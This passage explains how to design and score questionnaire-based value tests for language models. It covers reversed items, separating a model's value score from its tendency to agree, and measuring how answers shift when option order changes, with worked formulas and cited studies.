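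Negative questions are a poor choice for a test that records only "yes" or "no". Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence or using options that state the judgment, such as "I support what Elsa did" and "I oppose what Elsa did". "Agree" and "disagree" are probably less ambiguous than "yes" and "no" because they refer to a printed statement, but disagreeing with a negated statement still creates a double negative.

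### What mixed wording costs people

Psychologists have long argued about whether questionnaires should mix forward and reversed items. The main objection is that people misread the reversed ones. A hurried respondent may skip over "not" or assume that every statement is worded in the same direction. Even the students in the ProbVAA study, who answered paraphrases very consistently, did not fully reverse their answers when the statements were reversed.

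Misreading can also make a single value look like two. Suppose every pair of items correlates at 0.5 after the reversed answers are flipped, and a tenth of respondents then misread every reversed item. Reversed items still correlate at 0.5 with each other, because the same people misread all of them, but the correlation between forward and reversed items falls to 0.4 (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5). A factor analysis may then produce separate factors for forward and reversed items although both measure the same thing. The best-known case is the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which has five items in each direction. Researchers still dispute whether its two apparent factors reflect two kinds of self-esteem or only the wording.

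Reliability also falls, though not necessarily by much. For ten items in this example, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well a scale's items agree, would drop from 0.91 to 0.89.

Reversing a statement by replacing a word with its opposite can also change how harsh the statement sounds. American pollsters found in the 1940s that many more people would "not allow" public speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, although the two policies amount to the same thing. The survey researcher Bregje Holleman, whose work Huang and colleagues cite, tried to explain the difference by studying how people turn an attitude into "yes" or "no". The two versions of the statement about money use "let" and "stop", which closely resemble "allow" and "forbid", so a gap between the answers may partly reflect how harsh "stop" sounds.

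Defenders of mixed wording reply that a questionnaire with only forward items hides acquiescence and can look more reliable as a result. Suppose 40% of the variation in each answer comes from the value, 10% from a habit of agreeing and 50% from chance. Ten forward items would then have an alpha of 0.91, but a fifth of their shared variation would come from the habit. With half of the items reversed, alpha would drop to 0.86 even if respondents read every item correctly, because the habit would raise scores on one half and lower them on the other. The balanced total would still measure the value better.

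The case for mixing original and reversed statements is stronger for models than for people, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias accounts for far more of the differences between models than between people. A model that receives each item separately also has no basis for treating all the statements as pointing the same way. Models still have difficulty with negation, which is a reason to word the reversed statements carefully.

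### Checking whether the style of reversal matters

Even two careful ways of reversing a question can give different results. In his main experiment, Huang reversed each question by changing only "approve" to "oppose". As a check, he wrote a mirrored instrument that replaced the whole question. With the first method, the two versions of the restaurant item would ask whether the model approves of helping the user carry out his plan and whether it opposes helping him. With the second, they would be "Should the assistant help him carry out the plan?" and "Should the assistant try to talk him out of it?"

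The rewritten questions had to be affirmative, contain no negation and add no facts. Huang took seven of the twenty pairs from an earlier study. Each of the other thirteen included at least one new question, and the new questions were checked independently. The stories, answer formats and scoring stayed the same. He then ran both instruments on three models with extended reasoning turned off.

The table shows each model's overall tendency to answer "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative), and its estimated stance, where a positive value means the model favours breaking a moral rule for a greater benefit. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

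| Model | Pull, one word changed | Pull, whole question changed | Stance, one word changed | Stance, whole question changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.94 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.96 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.35 | −0.16 | −0.11 |

GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased under the first method but clearly favoured "no" under the second. By contrast, its *verdict attachment* weakened. This is a preference for the affirmative verdict (approving or opposing, whichever the question names) that remains after word, label and position are balanced. The attachment was strong, at 0.42, with letters in place of "yes" and "no", but fell to 0.13 when the whole question changed, too small to distinguish from zero.

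The shift in stance matters more for a value test. Both Claude models moved by about 0.2, from a lean towards following moral rules to almost no lean. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because each model's average stance moved by less than 0.01 when Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later.

It is less clear which method is closer to the truth. Huang notes that neither produces perfect logical opposites. There is no contradiction in holding that an assistant should neither help with the restaurant nor try to prevent it, so some of the extra "no" answers may reflect genuine middle positions. The check also covers only three models and one set of dilemmas. Still, its result is a good reason to write a second kind of reversal for some items and report whether the value score changes.

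### Rules for writing reversals

1. Reverse half of the items for each value, and not just half of the whole test. If every autonomy item is forward-keyed and every honesty item is reverse-keyed, the test is balanced overall, but a habit of agreeing will still raise the autonomy score and lower the honesty score. Showing every item in both directions achieves the balance automatically.
2. Prefer polar opposites to statements with "not". Opposites avoid the errors that negation causes and give middle positions a fair score. They do not remove response bias, which also appears on items without any negation. Keep a few strict negations to help interpret double rejections.
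3. Have people judge whether each pair is equivalent in scope and strength, using the two questions about agreeing with both and rejecting both. In a multilingual test, native speakers should do this separately for each language.
4. Put each version to the model in a fresh context, with no earlier questions or answers in view. A model that can see its answer to the first statement may simply match the second answer to it, and the pair will look consistent whatever the model would have said to the second statement alone.

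## Scoring forward and reversed items to separate values from agreement

When a test has both forward and reversed items, a researcher can use the same answers to compute one score for how much the model favours the value and another for how strongly it tends to agree or disagree regardless of the statement. Both scores use only the average answer, calculated separately for forward and reversed items.

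### One score for the value and one for the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with a short equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

- x is the answer, such as 4 for "agree" on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").
- m is the midpoint of the scale, here 3.
- k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed item.
- θ (theta) is the model's position on the value, on the same scale as the answers. If the value is autonomy, a θ above 3 means that the model favours it.
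- b is the response bias. A positive b raises every answer and a negative b lowers every answer.
- ε is the random variation in a single answer.

Over many items the random part mostly averages out. Call the average answer to the forward items F and the average answer to the reversed items R. Setting k to +1 and then to −1 gives:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The value pushes the two averages apart, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Subtracting R from F therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the value:

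θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward autonomy statements and 3.4 on the reversed ones. Its value score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, which indicates a mild preference for autonomy. Its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8, which indicates a stronger tendency to agree with statements in either direction.

A researcher who used only forward items would have reported 4.2, a clear preference for autonomy. A researcher who used only reversed items would have subtracted each answer from 6 to flip it and reported 2.6, a mild preference for protection.

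The same formulas work for two answers if "agree" counts as 1, "disagree" as 0 and the midpoint is 0.5. The imaginary model that agreed with both statements about money 95% of the time has a neutral θ of 0.5 and a b of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. The formulas also work for choices such as the restaurant item, where a researcher can count every answer "B" as 1 and treat the variants in which B means helping the user as forward-keyed. The bias b is then the model's tendency to choose whichever option is labelled B.

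The formulas are inaccurate when θ and b would push an average past either end of the scale. With θ = 4.5 and b = 0.8, the forward average should be 5.3, but no answer can exceed 5. The reversed average is 2.3, so the formulas give 4.35 for the value and 0.65 for the bias, both too low. In the extreme case, a model gives the same number to every item, as five of the 56 models in the study did. Its two averages are then equal, so its value score is exactly 3, whatever the number. A value score near the midpoint is therefore evidence of a middle position only if b is small.

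### Tests with too few reversed items

Most questionnaires use a simpler score. The researcher flips the answers to the reversed items and averages everything. A forward item then contributes θ + b, and a flipped reversed item contributes 6 − (6 − θ + b) = θ − b. If a share p of the items is reversed, the score is

(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

For the model with θ = 3.4 and b = 0.8, the result depends heavily on p.

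| Share of reversed items | Usual score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.20 | +0.80 |
| 10% | 4.04 | +0.64 |
| 25% | 3.80 | +0.40 |
| 40% | 3.56 | +0.16 |
| 50% | 3.40 | 0 |
| 100% | 2.60 | −0.80 |

A few reversed items do little good under this score. Reversing a tenth of the items removes only a fifth of the bias.

Averaging the items in each direction separately before combining the two averages avoids the problem, because the formulas for θ and b do not contain p. A researcher can therefore rescore an old, unbalanced test if it has some reversed items, but the estimate of θ will be less precise. With 18 forward items and 2 reversed ones, and equal random variation in every answer, the standard error of θ is about 1.7 times what it would be with 10 of each.

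Whoever designs a value test can change a model's results by choosing forward or reversed items. Meyer and colleagues scored each model once on the forward items and once on the reversed items. The two profiles differed substantially, even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, but were nearly the same for the average person.

### Scoring errors and how to catch them

Mistakes in this arithmetic are easy to make and hard to see in the results. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) corrects two such mistakes in the pair's earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). That audit asked 37 language models to answer a workplace survey as particular Lithuanian employees would, and compared the results with the answers of 263 real employees.

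Thirteen of the survey's 68 items were reverse-keyed. The file of human answers already had these items flipped, but the models' answers had not been flipped. On the item "I usually resist new ideas", the employees averaged 4.14 in the flipped file and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.97, so the model seemed to disagree strongly with the employees. Before flipping, the employees had averaged 1.86, so the model had answered much as they did.

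Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescored 36 models after flipping their answers. Every model's similarity to people rose, by a median of 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rose much more than others, so GPT-5.4 mini fell from first place in the published ranking to tenth.

The same oversight would be more serious in a balanced value test. The average of all the unflipped answers is (F + R)/2 = 3 + b. The value cancels out, so the researcher would report the response bias as if it were the value.

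The other error was in the audit's index of acquiescence, F − R. According to the formulas, this difference equals 2(θ − m), so it depends on the value but not on the bias. A respondent who agrees with everything scores zero, while one who consistently follows the content scores high. The employees' reversed answers had already been flipped, so the same subtraction gave 2b for them. The audit thus compared the employees' bias with the models' consistency. It reported that GPT-5.4 mini agreed more than people did by 1.29 human standard deviations. Applying the half-sum to unflipped answers from both reduced the gap to 0.21.

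Running the scoring code on invented respondents would expose either error before any real data arrive.

| Invented respondent | F | R | Correct θ | Correct b | F − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees strongly with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always supports autonomy | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Always opposes autonomy | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Always answers "neutral" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also recommend checking the real data. One item with an obvious answer, such as the one about resisting new ideas, is enough to show whether the two files use the same scoring direction.

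### Meyer and colleagues' test of 56 models

With many respondents, the correlation between F and R also shows what makes the respondents differ. If they differ mainly in how extraverted they are, the correlation will be negative, because people with a high forward average will have a low reversed average. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, it will be positive, because both averages will be high for some people and low for others.

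The correlation ρ also gives the size of each part. Write V for the variance of θ across respondents and B for the variance of b. If θ and b are unrelated and the random variation is negligible, the covariance of F and R is B − V and each average has variance B + V. It follows that

ρ = (B − V)/(B + V)

and the share of the variation that comes from response bias, B/(B + V), equals (1 + ρ)/2.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. They used 29 *instruments*, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from the 300-item personality inventory, one for each of the "Big Five" traits. The other 24 came from a battery on risk-taking, which includes questionnaires and choices between gambles. In the main condition, they gave the model each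 item in a fresh chat and told it to act as a respondent and return only a valid answer.

The table shows the correlation between the forward and reversed averages for each personality trait.

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without those that always gave one number | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
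| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Every correlation is positive for the models and negative for the people. The models' correlation of +0.81 for extraversion means that about 90% of the differences between them came from response bias. For people, the correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism puts that share at 9%. Across all the traits, the share ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people, as reported earlier. Random variation pulls both estimates towards 50%, so the true gap may be slightly wider.

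These shares do not measure the size of any one model's bias. If developers had trained all the models to have similar personalities, even a modest b would account for most of the differences between models. The absolute bias, averaged over the instruments with enough reversed items, was 0.09 for the average person and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for the models. The mean was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones.

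The average person is a demanding standard, because opposite biases cancel when the answers of thousands of people are combined. The proprietary models compare more favorably with a typical individual. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about double on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, size alone helped little. The correlation between bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait.

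For a value test, the comparison with individuals better indicates how biased a leading model is likely to be. The bias is probably moderate, but still large enough to change a ranking of models with similar values.

### Why a high Cronbach's alpha can come from bias alone

A habit of agreeing can do more than inflate Cronbach's alpha: it can produce a high value on its own. For n items whose answers have an average correlation r with each other, after the reversed items have been flipped, the formula is

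alpha = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Suppose a group of models hold exactly the same values. Differences in how readily they agree account for 60% of the variation in their answers to each item, and the other 40% is random. On ten forward items, every pair of items correlates at 0.6, and alpha is 6/6.4 = 0.94. That is excellent by the usual standards, although the questionnaire has measured how readily the models agree and not their values.

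Suppose the researcher reverses five of the ten items and flips their scores. The 20 pairs of items with the same keying still correlate at 0.6, but the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.6, so the average correlation is −0.07 and alpha falls to −1.67. If the 60% had come from real differences in values, alpha would have been 0.94 in both versions.

The real models behaved much like the imaginary ones. On instruments with no or almost no reversed items, their answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and on one behavioural task alpha fell to −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. Human answers were less consistent than the models' on the one-directional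 instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones, as one would expect if the instruments measure something real in people.

To test whether the pattern would disappear, Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they took its answers from its text or its token probabilities, and which end of the answer scale came first. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, and small and large models differed little.

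They also considered whether the models were misreading "not". When they kept only the reversed personality items without a negation, the correlations between forward and reversed averages changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. One of the risk questionnaires has a negation in only one of its 30 items. Misread negations therefore cannot explain much of the result, although a model could still misread a reversed item that has none.

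A high alpha is no evidence that a one-directional test measures a value, but it is much better evidence when the test is balanced. A low alpha on a balanced test is harder to interpret, because it can also occur when all the models hold the value equally and their scores differ only by random variation.

### Earlier tests with reversed personality items

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to much older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as being extraverted and being introverted.

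Their measure, *agree bias*, is the forward average minus the flipped reversed average. In our notation this is (θ + b) − (θ − b) = 2b, so their figures must be halved to compare them with b. They found an agree bias of 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, or a b of 0.3 and 0.75 on the five-point scale. The average in a sample of about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of the people in the sample, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

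Sühr and colleagues then had the models answer another questionnaire in the role of many characters. In people, the forward and reversed items of a trait fall at opposite ends of the same factor. Only GPT-4 showed some of this separation. Assigning characters makes a model's answers vary, but evidently does not guarantee that they vary as the trait predicts.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) used reversed items to rule out acquiescence as the reason models described themselves more favourably when a prompt contained many personality questions rather than one. GPT-4, for example, rated itself as more agreeable and less neurotic. Telling a model that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect, even with a single question.

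GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 0.81 points on a five-point scale with the standard questionnaire, 0.76 when every item was forward-keyed, and 0.38 when every item was reversed. If a growing tendency to agree had caused the shift, reversing all the items should have reversed the shift's direction, but it only halved the size. Averaging the two one-directional versions, as the formula for θ does, leaves a shift of about 0.57 points that agreement cannot explain.

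Balanced keying does not remove a bias toward answers people approve of. A model with this bias will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I am unkind", just as a kind person would, so θ includes the bias. The experiment also gives another reason to present each value item in a fresh context. Putting twenty items in one prompt may save money, but it may also change the answers.

### The bias runs in both directions

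The sign of b differed between models, which Meyer and colleagues take as evidence against two familiar explanations. A general habit of agreeing, perhaps learned from training to please users, would push b in the same direction for all models. A tendency to give answers that look good would affect θ rather than b.

Each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction within one inventory, but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A value of b estimated on a personality test is therefore a poor correction for a value test, so each instrument needs its own reversed items.

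*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including reasoning models, still have an extreme preference for either "yes" or "no". It also summarises a 2024 study by Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues, who compared 2,578 pairs of questions on nine models and found no human-like pattern of response biases.

Braun thought that evidence on acquiescence was thin, because only 176 of the questions concerned it and their wording ("wouldn't you say...") makes "yes" ambiguous. He gave about 38,000 prompts to each of five models, in English, German and Polish. Each classification question appeared in five forms: a neutral choice ("valid" or "void"), a plain yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?"), and questions beginning "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". He reported a lean towards "no" in English but no clear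 pattern in German or Polish.

The half-sum leads to a different conclusion. A model that answers by content will say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Over both questions, half of its answers will be "yes". Braun's published counts for the 3,394 English questions give these shares:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree...?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree...?" | Pull towards "yes" (b) |
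|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.01 |

On this measure, four models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no lean. The discrepancy arises because Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model picked the second option ("void") in the neutral question. This baseline is right for "Do you agree", where "no" means void, but wrong for "Do you disagree", where "no" means valid. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to the "disagree" questions 1,390 times, which is far more than the 479 times it picked "void" in the neutral question but far fewer than the 2,915 times it picked "valid", the correct baseline here.

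All five models endorsed the first option less often in both the "agree" and "disagree" forms than in the neutral form. The models may have tended to reject whatever the question asserted, or the neutral question may have inflated the first option's share by always listing it first. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reversed statements ("Do you agree that this clause is void?") and neutral questions in both orders.

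Huang and colleagues' finding that newer models lean towards "no" does not have this weakness, because they directly compared questions naming opposite judgments. The lean is also a bias against the word "yes", which differs from a bias against agreeing whenever answering "yes" does not mean agreeing with the statement.

### A precedent in clinical testing

Clinical psychologists have long built consistency checks into their questionnaires. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-false questionnaire used to assess mental disorders, has a scale called Variable Response Inconsistency that counts contradictory answers to pairs of items with similar or opposite content. Scores on the scale have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and clinicians traditionally treat a profile as invalid if it scores above 80.

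*MindShift* (2025) applied the MMPI to language models and found that Cronbach's alpha was high for models below this cut-off, while models above it gave untrustworthy results. The paper treats this as evidence that the MMPI's checks also work for models. Its other evidence is that prompts describing a trait moved large models' scores in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This shows that models can play a described character, but not that they have a measurable trait when no one has described one.

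Variable Response Inconsistency mainly checks for careless or random answers. It may miss a respondent who marks every item "true", because those answers contradict each other only on the pairs with opposite content. A companion scale, True Response Inconsistency, is a closer precursor of b because it uses only opposite pairs and records whether the contradictions lean towards "true" or "false".

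Clinicians use the clinical scales to discard profiles with too many contradictions. Here, the half-sum estimates the bias b, and the half-difference still gives a value score. Keeping that score makes sense when b is small. When b is near the end of the scale, the answers contain little besides the bias, so it is safer to discard the profile, as a clinician would.

### Limits of the study and the model

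Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk-taking, not values, and they leave open whether their results extend to other areas. The absolute bias averaged 0.30 on the personality instruments and 0.51 on the risk instruments, so it evidently depends on the subject. Some items are also poorly suited to language models. "I like to go to parties" presupposes a social life, and a model without one may default to a particular number on the scale. Statements about what the law should allow don't presuppose such experience, so a value test might show less bias.

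They also used greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), which can make a slight preference for "agree" look absolute. They think it implausible that sampling would change effects this large, but they did not test it. The ten proprietary models, the ones most people use, were too few for most statistical comparisons.

The equation adds the same b to every item and has no term for a tendency to choose extreme answers or the midpoint. If a model tends to answer "neutral", both its averages move towards 3, which shrinks θ and b and makes the model look moderate and unbiased.

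Misread items cause a more serious error. The averages in the first example, 4.2 and 3.4, could also come from a model with a θ of 4.2 and no tendency to agree. If it read the reversed items correctly, it would average 1.8 on them. If it misread two thirds of them as forward items, it would average (4.2 + 4.2 + 1.8)/3 = 3.4. The formulas would then wrongly indicate a bias and understate the value by 0.8.

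Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found what looks like a real case. Their newer study includes "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. One of these, Microsoft-Decision-1, scored 2.68 human standard deviations above the human average on the corrected index of acquiescence. A general habit of agreeing would have raised both its forward and reversed averages, but its forward average was slightly below the human one, while its reversed average was 6.2 standard deviations above. On "I usually resist new ideas", it averaged 3.86, compared with 1.86 for the employees. Several other decision models showed a milder version of this pattern, which is visible only when a study reports F and R separately.

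## Measuring how often answers change with order, and in which direction

The bias b describes how a model reacts to the direction of a statement. Option order needs its own measurement, because a model with no habit of agreeing may still favour whichever option comes first. The balanced orders that cancel this preference also show which answers changed and what they changed to.

Many studies reduce these changes to one score. Some count the items whose answer changes, which doesn't show whether the changed answers favour a position. Others tally how often a model picks each position, as Jensen and colleagues did for the nuclear benchmark, but the tally can be even no matter how many answers change. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) showed exactly how the tally and the count are related.

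### Flip rate and positional skew

The restaurant item has four options and is shown in all four rotations. A model that always chooses "warn" picks the second option, then the first, the fourth and the third, so it picks each position once. A model that always picks the first option gives four different answers.

The *flip rate* (FL) is the share of items whose chosen content changes at least once across the orders. The *positional skew* measures how unevenly the answers to those items are spread across the positions. With K options, it is the standard deviation of the positions' shares of these answers around 1/K, the share each position would have in an even split. The skew is 0 for an even split and, with four options, reaches its maximum of 0.43 when all these answers fall on the same position.

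Ok and colleagues combine the two in a few steps. Call the share of all answers at position r f(r), and the share of the changing items' answers there g(r). Items that never change contribute exactly 1/K to every position, so

f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = FL × [g(r) − 1/K]

Every deviation in the overall tally is therefore the deviation among the changing items, multiplied by the flip rate. The same holds for the standard deviations:

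pooled spread = flip rate × positional skew

The *pooled spread* is the standard deviation of the overall position shares. A researcher can calculate all three quantities for a value test because none of them requires a correct answer.

The formula requires every option to appear in every position equally often. With four randomly drawn orders, the two sides of the formula differed by about a sixth in a typical case, because even a model that always gives the same answer then picks some positions more often than others. Ok and colleagues show how to subtract this unevenness.

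A model can have a positive flip rate but no skew. Suppose it picks the first, third, second and fourth options in the four rotations of the restaurant item. Its answers are "help", "dissuade", "dissuade" and "refer", but it picks each position once. Skews can also cancel out between items if a model favours the first option on some and the last on others.

### Two models with the same pooled spread

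These two invented models have the same pooled spread, but for different reasons.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Position shares, changing items only | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 |
| Positional skew | 0.112 | 0.225 |
| Position shares, all items | 0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.19 | 0.328, 0.224, 0.224, 0.224 |
| Pooled spread | 0.045 | 0.045 |

On a 200-item value test, reordering the options changes model X's answers to 80 items and model Y's answers to 40. A claim based on a single item is therefore twice as likely to depend on order for model X. When model Y's answer does change, it usually picks whichever option comes first, so its answers to those 40 items are poor evidence of its values.

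Always printing the autonomy option first would distort the two models' total scores by about the same amount. If that option gains as much from being first as any other option would, the share of autonomy answers would rise by 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 6 percentage points for model X and by 0.20 × (0.64 − 0.25) = 7.8 points for model Y.

It makes sense to remove the letters for model Y and see whether the lean disappears. That would probably help less with model X, and there the researcher should report how often the model chose each answer across the orders instead of naming a single choice for each item.

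A model has more chances to change its answer when it is tested on more orders. In a comparison of eight models, the average flip rate was 38% over the four rotations of the answer options and 47% over all 24 orders. A flip rate from two-option items, which have only two orders, is therefore not comparable with one from four-option items.

The skew is also unreliable in small tests. If only four items change, the skew is calculated from 16 answers, and chance alone would produce a skew of about 0.11, the same as model X's.

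### What each number tracks in real models

Ok and colleagues tested 41 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from seven open-weight families on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. They took the letter with the highest first-token probability as the answer, so repeating a prompt could not change the answer.

The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.33 for the skew. This is partly arithmetic. If an item's answer changes, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so an accurate model has little room to flip, a limit that doesn't apply to value items. But the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option tests where accuracy was low enough that every item could have flipped.

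For value tests, a better guide to which items will flip is the gap in probability between the two leading options in the original order. Items with a small gap were likely to flip. When Ok and colleagues compared a random flipping item with a random stable one, the flipping item had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Among items that the model answered wrongly in every order, the figure was 76%, so the gap isn't just another measure of accuracy.

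The skew reflected a general preference for certain letters, or for the positions they marked. Ok and colleagues estimated this preference from 5% of the items and compared it with the positions of the changing answers in the rest. The two usually matched closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the researchers assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the similarity fell to −0.10.

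Relying on the pooled spread alone can reverse a conclusion. Ok and colleagues compared base models with versions of them trained further. In about one in six of the comparisons where both measures clearly changed, the pooled spread and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. In these cases, the further-trained model typically changed its answers less often, but the changes that remained favoured certain letters more strongly.

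When a model's answers are sampled, the flip rate also includes changes that would have occurred without reordering. Ok and colleagues measured these by asking three proprietary models the same questions twice in the same order. GPT-6 luna gave a different answer on 16.8% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 21.0% when it changed. The figures were 1.7% and 1.6% for GPT-6.1 sol, and 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 terra. GPT-6 luna's flip rate over four orders was 34%, but most of those flips may not have been due to order.

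### What corrections change

Researchers can correct for order in two main ways. *Prior correction* estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out of its answer probabilities. *Reversal averaging* shows the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product, which is also the option with the highest average log probability.

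The table shows each method's results in Ok and colleagues' tests with at least three options. For prior correction, they tested PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues developed. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages.

| | No correction | Prior correction | Reversal averaging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in positional skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
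| Range of accuracy as the correct answer moves between letters (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in share of items with the same wrong answer in every order (points) | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

Reversal averaging makes fewer answers change with order, while prior correction mostly alters the direction of the changes. The two methods look about equally good if judged only by the range of accuracy. Averaging is better for ranking models by a value, because prior correction left as many rankings dependent on order as before.

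With four options, reversing the list swaps A with D and B with C. Averaging over the two orders cancels a steady preference for earlier letters, because every option gains in one order what it loses in the other. It doesn't fully cancel a preference for A alone, because the options at the ends each appear as A once, while those in the middle never do. Averaging over all four rotations avoids this problem.

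The last row of the table shows that when reversal averaging stopped an item's answer from changing with order, the stable answer was wrong about 39% of the time. In nine out of ten of these wrong items, the answer was the option the model had chosen most often across the orders before averaging.

A value item has no wrong answer, so the option a model chooses most often across balanced orders is a reasonable estimate of what it favours, but it may not be a firm preference. Suppose the model answers "help", "help", "warn" and "dissuade" in four orders. A majority vote returns "help", and a flip rate calculated after the vote is zero by construction, even though half of the original answers were different. Researchers should therefore calculate the flip rate from the individual answers and report "help" as the leading answer, with two votes out of four.

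### Measures based on probabilities

A flip rate counts only changes in the chosen option. If "warn" has a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in another, the chosen option stays the same, although the model's preference looks much weaker in the second.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) defines two measures that use the full answer probabilities. *Permutation sensitivity* is the average difference between the answer probabilities in any two orders. *Positional bias* is how far the average probability of each position departs from an even split. A model with no permutation sensitivity has no positional bias, but the reverse isn't true, because the answer probabilities can change with order and still average out evenly across positions.

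Their results for older models fit the later findings about corrections. Llama 2 7B had a permutation sensitivity of 0.67 on reading questions. Reweighting the letters so that each position received equal probability overall lowered it only to 0.58. Averaging over all orders necessarily reduced it to zero, and raised accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%. Reweighting worked better in some comparisons between two options. It cut permutation sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.16 when FlanT5 11B judged which of two summaries was more coherent. Correcting for the average lean can greatly reduce sensitivity when most items lean the same way.

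An earlier pair of measures came from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a survey that gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. About half the scenarios had no clearly better choice. Each scenario appeared in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two orders of the actions.

*Question-form consistency* is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the answer probabilities differ between question forms. With two actions and base-2 logarithms, consistency ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the probabilities are identical across forms. Scherrer and colleagues paired it with *entropy*, averaged over the forms. The entropy for a form is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it chooses each action half the time.

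The table shows these measures for four invented models that answer two-option items in both orders. For the flip rate, the researcher records one answer per order.

| How the model answers | Flip rate | Positional skew | Question-form consistency | Entropy within a form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by content | 0 | Undefined, as nothing flips | 1 | 0 |
| Always the first option | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
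| First option on half the items, second on the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At random, each option half the time | About 0.5 | About 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last three models choose each action half the time on every item, so their average answers are identical. Entropy separates the random model from the two that follow position, and the positional skew separates those two from each other.

Scherrer and colleagues found that most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios. Some were also uncertain in the clear ones, sometimes because their answers depended on the form of the question. The models are now old, and using one score for all six forms combines the effects of order and wording, so they can't be separated. The pair of measures is still useful when a value test samples many answers per variant.

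### Whether the same items score highest in both orders

Researchers who want to know which items or values a model favours most can score every item with the answers in one order, score it again with them in the other, and correlate the two lists of scores.

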